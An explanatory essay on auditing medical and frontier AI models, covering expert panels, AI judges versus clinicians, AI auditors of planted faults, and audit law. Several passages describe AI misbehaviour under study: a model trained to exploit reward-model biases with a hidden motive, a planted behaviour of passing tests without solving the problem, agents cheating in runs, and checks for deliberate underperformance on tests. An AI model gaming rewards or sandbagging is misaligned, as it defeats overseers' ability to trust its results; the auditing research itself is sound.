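Judgments about acceptability are harder to check. Whether a classifier should be allowed to rely on sun damage depends partly on which errors a clinic will tolerate, and auditors can't look that up in a record. They can ask experts for a related forecast, such as how many melanomas the model will miss among the next 500 patients, but they have to wait for the result. Skill at judging one kind of claim also may not carry over to another. For example, a radiologist who knows which machines a hospital uses may not know how a model will react to a tinted image.

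Seed questions provide less information when the same cause can affect the answers to several of them. If ten questions all concern one hospital's scanners, an expert who hasn't heard about a software update could get every one wrong. Calleo estimates that in three studies with 18 to 21 seed questions, the questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Auditors should therefore draw seed questions from several hospitals, laboratories or networks.

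### What two or three raters can support

Many audits have only two or three domain experts, as the dermatology audit did. Performance weights are hard to justify with so few. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, far more than the ten or so questions in a typical study. A small panel can still use seed questions to catch gross overconfidence like analyst C's, then weight the remaining experts equally.

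Agreement between a few raters is useful if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Two of them would agree on 58% of the questions and be right on 84% of those. Three would all agree on 37% and be right on 93% of those. Doctors who trained on the same textbook may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

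Kappa is also imprecise when there are few cases. In the first example above, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76 with 100 cues. With 15 cues, the number Google's panel discussed, it would run from about 0.2 to 1. More cues would narrow the interval, but kappa would still measure agreement between those two doctors, not among dermatologists in general.

Two or three experts can be enough to suggest what a cue might mean, because auditors can test the suggestion on other evidence. One clinician's comment about portable X-ray machines is worth following up even if nobody else thought of it. But two or three experts are too few to support a precise probability of harm, and averaging their answers can hide a warning. If three experts put the chance that a model will miss melanomas on dark skin at 60%, 5% and 5%, the average is about 23%, which none of them believes. The first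 expert may have misread the question or may know of cases the others haven't seen, so the auditor should ask for the experts' reasons before combining their numbers.

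## Using AI in place of either specialist

Finding even two or three domain experts can be difficult, and few hospitals employ an interpretability specialist. AI could replace either, but each use needs separate evidence that it works, because a model that judges medical advice well may still be poor at identifying what another model depends on.

### AI judges and Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared five AI judges with six clinicians from a Rwandan district hospital. Five language models and local clinicians had answered medical questions written by community health workers. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any criterion on which their scores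 differed by more than a point.

An AI judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four of 11 criteria, the most of any single model. GPT-5 scored more harshly than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more leniently on eight. A weighted jury of several models matched the clinicians on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these same clinicians' scores. A jury with equal weights matched them on one.

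The AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with clinicians. The average kappa was 0.53 between two AI judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. A measure of agreement across each whole group was slightly higher for the clinicians, at 0.55 compared with 0.50 for the AI judges. An auditor who saw only the AI judges' scores could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

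Every AI judge failed on one criterion, the potential for demographic bias. The judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw some potential for bias. The clinicians could be wrong, since the study has no answer key apart from their judgement. One way to check would be to change only the patient's sex or ethnicity in a question and see whether the advice changes without a medical reason.

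The prompt was also basic, with the scoring criteria and four examples but no Rwandan guidelines or information about local diseases. Williams and colleagues think a fuller prompt might narrow the gap. The judges were 2025 models, so newer ones might do better too.

In an older comparison from chemistry, *ChemCrow* (2023) tested GPT-4 against a system that gives a language model chemistry tools. Expert chemists, who assessed whether the chemistry was correct, strongly preferred the system with tools. An AI grader, told to mark the answers like a teacher, ranked the two differently. Drawing on the company's experience of attacking its own systems to find weaknesses, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly concludes that automation helps testers cover more risks but human involvement remains crucial. Both papers predate current models, and Microsoft's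 lessons don't come from a controlled comparison.

### When experts supply the answer first

AI judges did much better in a South African study, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 hospital cases and then scored other diagnoses of the same patients, most of them made by AI. A jury of three language models scored the same diagnoses, and second panels of doctors re-scored 30 of them.

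The jury was stricter than the first panels but ranked the diagnoses in a similar order. It also made severe errors less often than the doctors who re-scored cases. A severe error means rating a diagnosis as much safer than the first panel did. Among diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous, the jury made this error on 4.2% and the doctors on 16.7%. The doctors' figure is uncertain because they re-scored so few cases, and it probably represents two errors out of 12.

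Unlike the Rwandan judges, the jury was given the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer in its prompt. It therefore replaced the doctor who compares an answer with a reference, not the doctor who diagnoses the patient. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, although they also used different tasks and scoring criteria. In an audit, an AI judge could apply a dermatologist's list of acceptable cues to thousands of images, but the jury study doesn't show that it could write the list.

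*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, but the agreement varies widely by task, scoring criteria and model. It concludes that AI judges should complement experts rather than replace them.

### An AI auditor for stroke models

Using AI in place of the interpretability specialist appeals most to organisations that have domain experts but nobody to examine the model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that the clinical teams that deploy models rarely include statisticians, and that auditing software is rarely ready to run on a new model. An AI agent could write and run the tests.

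Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with planted faults. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using data from a large public trial, and made three faulty copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Another had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as an age of 69. The third reversed the effect of an established risk factor:

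f′(x) = f(x) − 2[f(x) − f(x_ref)] = 2f(x_ref) − f(x)

Here f(x) is the log-odds that the sound model gives a patient, and x_ref is the same patient without the risk factor. If drowsiness raises a patient's risk from 27% to 50% in the sound model, it lowers the risk from 27% to 12% in the faulty copy.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without knowing which were faulty. It could only choose inputs and read the predictions, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits of faulty models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 faulty models.

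GPT-6 Astra missed only one fault, a reversed risk factor called visuospatial disorder, which is difficulty judging where things are in space. Recognising a reversal takes medical knowledge, because the auditor must know whether the factor should raise or lower the risk. But this was also the smallest reversal, with an average effect of 0.29 on the log-odds, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. Planting an equally small reversal in a well-known factor, such as age, would show whether size or medical knowledge was the obstacle. GPT-6 Astra found the other seven reversals without a list of risk factors, so it has textbook knowledge of strokes.

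False alarms were a bigger problem. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the model, 60% failed the check. Most of those failures described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted fault, it nearly always listed that fault first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the researchers couldn't find the first listed problem in the model. So an auditor who doesn't know whether a model is clean can't trust the first listed problem without checking it.

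The AI was also poor at judging correspondence, that is, which of a model's patterns were true of patients. It listed 601 relationships in the clean models that it considered unexpected. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of factors. After the researchers discarded relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, but an ordinary statistical scan did about as well, at 30%.

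Liu and Yang's purpose-built program found all 24 faults. Its task was easier because they knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so the test doesn't show what an AI auditor would find without being told which kinds to expect.

### AI auditors that read activations

Access to the models' internals made little difference in the stroke study, where two neural networks were small enough to describe from their predictions. It matters more for language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the tool for describing activations in ordinary language that Anthropic later used on Mythos 5. The agent investigated a language model with a hidden motive. The model's developers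 had trained it on documents about 52 invented biases in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and taught it to exploit most of them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer and read descriptions of the activations that identified this as a known bias of the scoring software. It did this without access to the training data. But according to Noqta (2026), agents with the tool identified the hidden motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other agents. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports that three out of four human teams succeeded in an earlier game with the same kind of target. The human teams could use training data and other tools, so the figures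 aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the agent is ready to replace a team.

The descriptions can also get the general subject right but the details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, for instance, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. In a medical or chemical audit, this kind of error could ruin the finding. If a description names the wrong drug from the right family, a pharmacologist might investigate an interaction that the model doesn't represent.

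Other tests have planted faults that anyone could recognise. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trained models to promote a fictional dessert, defend the ancient theory that planets move in small circles upon larger ones, or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Its method ranked the feature for the planted aim first every time. The texts that activated the dessert feature most strongly named the dessert, so interpreting them didn't require a domain expert.

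None of the 14 hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted concerned medicine or chemistry either. A few concerned programming, including one in which the model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A programmer who had seen colleagues cheat on tests might have known what to try next. The agent was a small model, though, and a stronger one might also have worked out what to try.

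*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an experiment showing that the background documents given to an AI auditor can also affect its findings. People who use an AI auditor to compare two models should therefore give it the same documents both times.

### The argument for substitution

The simplest argument for using AI is cost. The Rwandan clinicians earned about $9.17 for each answer they scored, 75 times what the most expensive AI judge cost per answer. At those rates, scoring 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and under $400 with AI. The lower cost also allows an audit to cover more cases. In the South African study, the specialists scored 330 diagnoses and the AI jury scored 3,334. A hospital could also afford to repeat an AI audit after every software update.

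Models also now match or beat clinicians on many tasks. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, found that AI answers to the Rwandan health workers' questions were generally better than local clinicians' answers. Some disagreements between AI judges and clinicians may therefore be the clinicians' mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues found a case in which specialists marked down a diagnosis for leaving out tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. The clinicians in Rwanda were also biased towards answers written by other humans, more strongly than any AI judge was towards answers from its own model family.

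A Kenyan study supports this argument but also suggests a limit to it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, AI answers were very likely to earn high ratings on most criteria. Clinicians' answers were very likely to earn them on only two, relevance to the local context and avoiding demographic or socio-economic bias. Avoiding bias is also the criterion on which every AI judge failed in Rwanda.

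### Whether the judge shares the model's blind spots

The main objection to AI judges is that they may miss the audited model's errors, because language models learn from similar text. A judge can miss most of these errors and still agree closely with experts. If a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the judge misses 6 of the wrong ones but assesses the rest correctly, the judge agrees with a perfect expert on 94% of the answers.

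AI judges can share a blind spot even if they don't favour models from their own developer. Rouillard and colleagues found that their judges didn't give significantly higher scores to diagnoses from their own developer's models. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used models from three companies to look for cheating in 40 runs by AI agents, and all three cleared every run. Their agreement is some evidence against favouritism, but judges with the same blind spot would also have agreed. The study's better evidence for using AI judges is that those from all three companies reliably detected conspicuous cheating that the researchers already knew about.

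The South African data contain some evidence that AI judges share errors. Based on the published rates, the first panels rated about 95 diagnoses as dangerous. At least one AI judge made a severe error on eight of these, and at least two made the same error on five. If the three judges had erred independently at the same rates, two or more would be expected to err together on fewer than one diagnosis. Adding judges from other companies therefore provides less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

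However, shared errors don't always come from shared training. In one of the eight cases, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis dangerous partly because the patient was young, but the judges' prompt didn't include the patient's age. Any judge who didn't know the age could have made the same mistake. In another case, about tuberculosis, the specialists made the error. The judges also missed demographic bias in answers by Rwandan clinicians, so that failure isn't specific to AI answers.

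Planted faults alone can't settle the matter. A program added the faults to Liu and Yang's stroke models, so there was no reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to make the same errors. An experiment would need to compare errors that a language model makes on its own with planted errors that domain experts rate as equally hard to spot. The correct answers would have to come from patients' later diagnoses, laboratory measurements or reproduced attacks, so that neither the experts nor the AI graded their own work.

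Domain experts, an AI judge from the audited model's family and an AI judge from another family would then look for the errors without knowing their source. Each would judge half the cases with local records, such as treatment guidelines or a hospital's referral rules, and half without. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Model's own errors | Planted errors | Effect of local records |
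|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge shares the model's blind spots | AI misses more than experts do | AI does about as well as experts | Small |
| AI judge lacks local information | AI misses more | AI misses more when they depend on local facts | AI misses fewer |
| AI judge can replace the expert | AI does at least as well | AI does at least as well | Similar for both |

If only the judge from the model's own family missed the model's errors, using a judge from another company would solve the problem. If both AI judges missed them, the audit would still need a person. Distinguishing a miss rate of 30% from one of 10% would take about 60 errors of each kind, more than twice the number of faulty models in the stroke study.

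*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses part of this design for research papers. Claude models insert errors into a paper and its code, and GPT-5.6, a model from a different family, looks for them. A separate study compares expert reviewers with and without an AI audit agent. Researchers could test the second substitution in the same way by giving doctors a set of faulty and clean medical models, with help from either an interpretability specialist or an AI auditor. At least some faults should depend on facts that aren't in textbooks, such as which patients a clinic refers elsewhere, and neither team should know what kind of fault to expect.

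## Who does what, in what order and with what access

When an interpretability specialist and a radiologist audit a model together, they have to decide who goes first. The specialist can find a cue the model uses and ask the radiologist to judge it, or the radiologist can name a failure they are worried about and ask the specialist to look for it. They can also work separately and compare results. The earlier example of a collapsed-lung model that may rely on chest drains illustrates how the order affects what they find.

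*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the results of a model with this problem. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without.

### Three orders of work

If the interpretability specialist goes first, an image generator or a sparse autoencoder might reveal that a thin bright line raises the model's output. The radiologist then recognises the line as a drain and knows that drains are inserted after the diagnosis. The pneumonia team handled the asthma rule in this order, and the dermatology audit followed the same order. Working this way can reveal cues that no doctor would have suspected, but the tool may not pick up the drain, or the specialist may discard it. A specialist with 40 candidate features and two hours of a radiologist's time might drop the one for thin lines because it looks like a simple edge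 detector, and the radiologist would never see it.

If the radiologist starts, the first test needs only the model's answers. The radiologist suggests that the model may be relying on chest drains, someone sorts the X-rays by whether they show one, and the team compares accuracy in the two groups. The sorting can be slow because datasets often don't record such details. A gap in accuracy may not be due to the drain, since treated patients can differ in other ways, such as how far the lung has collapsed. To check, the interpretability specialist can edit the drain out of the images and run the model again. This order tests only what the radiologist thinks of, so if the model also relies on heart monitor wires and nobody suspects them, the audit will miss them.

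When the two work separately, the radiologist reviews the model's mistakes and lists the cues they fear it uses, while the interpretability specialist lists whatever they find with their tools. A finding that appears on both lists, such as a chest drain, has support from two sources, and one that appears on only one list gives the team something to test next. Working separately takes more time, and the team may not notice that the specialist's "bright line near the ribs" is the radiologist's "chest drain" unless they go through the images together.

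Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what both people missed. Ecologists count animals by catching some, marking them and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the specialist lists *a* cues, the radiologist lists *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / m

If one list has 8 cues, the other has 6 and 3 appear on both, the estimated total is 16. The two lists contain 11 different cues, so about 5 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that cues found by one person are no easier for the other to find. Conspicuous cues such as drains violate this assumption and increase the overlap, so 16 is probably too low. This estimate is impossible if either person sees the other's list before making their own.

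One compromise is for the radiologist, before seeing any of the specialist's results, to list the cues they fear the model relies on. That might take an hour, and the rest of the audit can then start from what the interpretability tools find.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues propose a full procedure for auditing medical AI. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, the team included clinicians, computer scientists and ethicists. Their procedure adapts a general framework by Raji and colleagues and divides the work between developers, who can change the model, and users such as hospital staff, who can change only how they use it.

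| Step | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State the intended use and anticipate the effect on care | Check that the intended use fits their clinic and define the effect they want |
| Mapping | List known risks, including unpublished evidence and risks from the training data | Map the clinical pathway, including unusual inputs and patient groups at risk |
| Collecting materials | Describe the training and test data | Describe the data from their own clinic |
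| Testing | Review errors, compare subgroups and try altered or difficult inputs | Do the same, with altered or difficult inputs where possible |
| Reflection | Retrain the model, move its cut-off or change its intended use | Add human oversight, limit the model's use or withdraw it |

During mapping, auditors rank the possible failures by a risk priority number, which combines scores for how severe a failure would be, how often it would happen and how likely staff are to detect it. Liu and colleagues give the example of an audit of a model that detects hip fractures. The audit scored severity from 1 to 4 and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out detection because staff would have struggled to detect most of the failures. The number is only for setting priorities, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it to measure safety.

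The hip audit's main finding came from reviewing the model's errors, where abnormal bones and joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, appeared unusually often. The auditor then had all such hips in the dataset labelled, and the model was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of the whole dataset. Abnormal hips therefore made up at most 5% of the dataset, which is why the overall error rate could stay low despite such a serious fault. Finding the fault required someone who could recognise an abnormal hip, but it didn't require reading the model's activations.

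Reviewing errors works less well for finding shortcuts that produce correct answers. Liu and colleagues say auditors should also count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process. But the collapsed-lung model would get most patients with drains right, so those cases wouldn't be among the mistakes under review. The reviewer would have to notice that the patients the model missed had no drains. The procedure therefore also includes subgroup tests, and domain experts help choose the subgroups.

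Liu and colleagues don't specify who should carry out the audit. The work requires clinical, computational and bioinformatics skills, which standard medical courses don't teach together. The radiologists' college for Australia and New Zealand recommends that each department appoint a suitably skilled radiologist to audit its AI regularly, but people with the right training are rare. In the hip example, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor who works at a machine learning institute, did the audit alone. Having one auditor avoids misunderstandings between fields, but it leaves nobody from either field to challenge the auditor's interpretation.

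The procedure is still a proposal, and recent practice falls short of its call for repeated audits. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Some hospitals may have had one that the studies didn't mention.

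### An international principle on expertise

Regulators also want people from several fields to work on medical AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten guiding principles in January 2025 (FDA, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*). The first is that developers should understand a device's intended use well and draw on multidisciplinary expertise throughout its life cycle (IMDRF, 2025). US, UK and Canadian regulators asked for the same expertise in an earlier version, but the principle's heading did not mention intended use (MHRA, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*).

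The principles were still current in April 2026, when IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) built on them and described them as underpinning every step of the life cycle.

The principle gives auditors little help in dividing the work. The earlier version describes the expertise in terms of clinical workflow and the benefits and risks to patients, but it doesn't name any professions or set an order. A developer could satisfy that wording with good clinicians and engineers even if nobody examined what the model's outputs depend on.

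### How people from different fields manage to work together

Sociologists and historians of science have proposed several explanations of how people cooperate across fields, and each implies different requirements for a joint audit.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to discuss a field fluently without being able to do its work. Collins, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, answered technical questions alongside a physicist. Of the nine physicists who judged the answers, seven couldn't tell which were Collins's and two picked Collins as the physicist. An interpretability specialist with this kind of expertise in radiology would understand why the timing of a drain matters without being able to read an X-ray.

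Peter Galison argues that specialists may need little common ground to cooperate. In physics, theorists, experimenters and engineers work together in what he calls a *trading zone*, where they develop a simplified common language for a limited exchange. They don't have to agree on what its terms mean outside that exchange.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the specimens and maps that trappers, amateur collectors and scientists shared at a California zoology museum. They called these *boundary objects*, which are stable enough for every group to recognise but flexible enough for each to use for its own purposes.

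The dermatology audit had all of these, so its success can't show which mattered most. The pairs of altered images worked as boundary objects because engineers could treat them as the output of a loss function and dermatologists could treat them as two moles. The merged list of descriptions provided a simple common language. Two of the researchers, DeGrave and Janizek, were training in both medicine and computer science.

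DeGrave and colleagues write that explaining even one prediction takes a high level of expertise in both AI and dermatology. But once the researchers had designed the procedure, the dermatologists could describe the images without knowing how the generator worked. Training in both fields may therefore matter more for designing an audit than for carrying it out. A team without anyone trained in both could test this by repeating the procedure on the same classifiers.

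Interviews in the Netherlands suggest that choosing a boundary object can be difficult. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about clinical decision support systems. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it within their existing routine, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance. The two groups can easily share a figure such as an AUC, but a clinician can't work out from it what to do. A set of misclassified X-rays would probably serve an audit better, because both groups can work with it directly.

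The clinicians also developed practical expertise by experimenting with the systems. This differs from interactional expertise, which people acquire mainly through long conversation with specialists. If Mingels and Penders are right, auditors should let clinicians try a model on cases they choose themselves before anyone explains how it works. But the interviews were about everyday use, and 16 people are too few to show how common these views are. Interviews also don't show whether the two groups would develop a common language by working together.

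A shared document can also conceal a misunderstanding, as happened with the prompts that wrongly told Anthropic's models they were offline.

### Goodfire's biomedical partnerships

Some companies now offer interpretability as a service to organisations that have their own domain experts. Goodfire announced a collaboration with Mayo Clinic in 2025 to study AI models of the genome. It had already examined Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA. Some of the sparse autoencoder features it found in the model matched known biology, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Goodfire also worked with Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease, to study a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire reported that the model's predictions depended heavily on the fragments' lengths.

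These projects follow the specialist-first order, but they aim to make discoveries rather than decide whether a model is safe to use. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability produces useful results, and Prima Mente would benefit from a new marker of Alzheimer's.

An auditor would ask whether fragment length is a sign of the disease or depends on how each clinic stored and processed its blood samples. If the patients with Alzheimer's came mostly from one clinic, the model could have learned to recognize that clinic's handling. A biologist would want samples from patients and healthy people that the same laboratory had processed in the same way.

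### How frontier developers divide the work

Developers of the most capable AI models publish system cards, long documents that report pre-release tests. These tests include work by chemists, biologists and security experts as well as *white-box* analysis, which examines a model's internals. The cards mostly report the two kinds of work separately.

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports most of its white-box work in a chapter on alignment and covers chemical, biological and cyber risks in a later chapter. Anthropic's biology and cyber teams test the model and summarise their findings, another team reviews the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision.

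One experiment in the card combined interpretability with biology. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, then gave it biology questions. If its score had risen, that would have suggested that the model was holding back when it recognised a test. The interpretability specialists changed the model, and the biology questions came from an existing set, so neither group had to interpret the other's results.

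The cards from later in the year keep the same broad division. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises chemical and biological risks, cyber tests and alignment under separate headings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card for Anthropic's newest models, lists separate sections for biological threats, cyber and alignment risk.

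The division of work matters because the judgement about weapons risk rests heavily on what experts see in the model's answers. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the second conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures when experts and non-experts questioned it. A chemist can judge that an answer is poor, but not whether the model could have given a better one. White-box analysis might help by looking for signs that the model recognised the test or was deliberately underperforming.

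Third-party notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggest another way the groups could work together. *Section 2* describes tests by two experts in chemical weapons defence, who found the model useful but not capable of new insights. *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "rootkit/backdoor". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer.) A security analyst could check these labels using near misses, such as a legitimate administrator's tool that works much like a rootkit.

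OpenAI uses interpretability when it scores tests of dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes OpenAI as using probes to identify refusals, which it counts as correct answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the probe identifies 15 refusals, the adjusted score is 75%. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, provided the probe finds the refusals. But the commentary attributes the model's few large gains on these tests to the adjustment. A domain expert could read the 15 flagged responses and check whether the model withheld an answer or didn't know it.

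OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also uses classifiers that read activations to detect people misusing its models for cyberattacks. These classifiers are a safeguard during use, so an audit would still have to establish how often they miss an attack.

### Access to the model

Outside auditors rarely get a model's weights. Liu and colleagues say intellectual property is the usual reason and argue that auditors can get most of the benefit without them by running the model on new cases. This is true for many audits of the kind they propose. The subgroup test for drains needs only the model's predictions, and GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted faults in the stroke models without access to their internals.

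An audit that starts with an interpretability specialist can depend on access to the model's internals. The dermatology team, for example, could audit only classifiers whose full networks it could get. In the hip audit, Oakden-Rayner had the model itself, its saliency maps and internal design documents, which is better access than Liu and colleagues expect others to get. At OpenAI, outside investigators couldn't even query the model behind most of the agents.

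Auditors should decide what question the audit will answer before they agree on access. If a radiologist can name the cue they suspect the model wrongly relies on, the model's predictions and a few hundred labelled images may be enough. If nobody knows which cue to suspect, the interpretability specialist will need to search the model's internals, or at least run it on a very large number of altered inputs. Where a developer won't release the weights, the specialist could work on the developer's premises or send analyses for its staff to run. Sending analyses protects the weights better, but the auditor then has to trust that the staff ran them as requested.

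### What Illinois will require from 2028

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a hospital's X-ray classifier, which takes far less computation to train.

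In May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from doing the audit, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the audit. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, a legislator who supports the bill, as expecting small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the work.

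Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Act now requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This clause concerns the auditing firm's experience, so it doesn't clearly require those people to work on the audit. It also doesn't mention chemists, biologists or security analysts, although the catastrophic risks the law covers include cyberattacks by unsupervised AI and help with chemical weapons.

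One reason for this gap is that the auditor examines the developer's compliance rather than the model's fitness for a particular use. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before the governor signed the bill, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and to assess the developer's internal controls. An accountant could do much of that by comparing the developer's published safety plan with its records. But the plan must also describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, and an auditor without a chemist could confirm that a test took place but not judge whether it was any good.

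The bill grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but that clause doesn't mention weights or activations. Developers may require auditors to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Interpretability specialists could work under those conditions if they could run the model, but they might have to argue that running it is necessary to check compliance.

The rules on independence are stricter. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The developer must publish the audit report, describe the nature of any redactions and justify them. At OpenAI, the outside investigators could say whether a redaction affected their conclusions, which is more useful to a reader than the company's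 explanation.

The bill requires the lead auditor to sign the report to certify its results, and requires the report to list everyone who worked on it. One signature is enough when one person can judge all the evidence, but few lead auditors could do that for a finding about both a model's activations and a chemical synthesis. In a joint audit, the interpretability specialist could sign for representation and influence, and the chemist for correspondence. The person responsible for the model's use, such as a hospital's medical director, should sign for acceptability, because that person has to decide which errors patients can reasonably bear.
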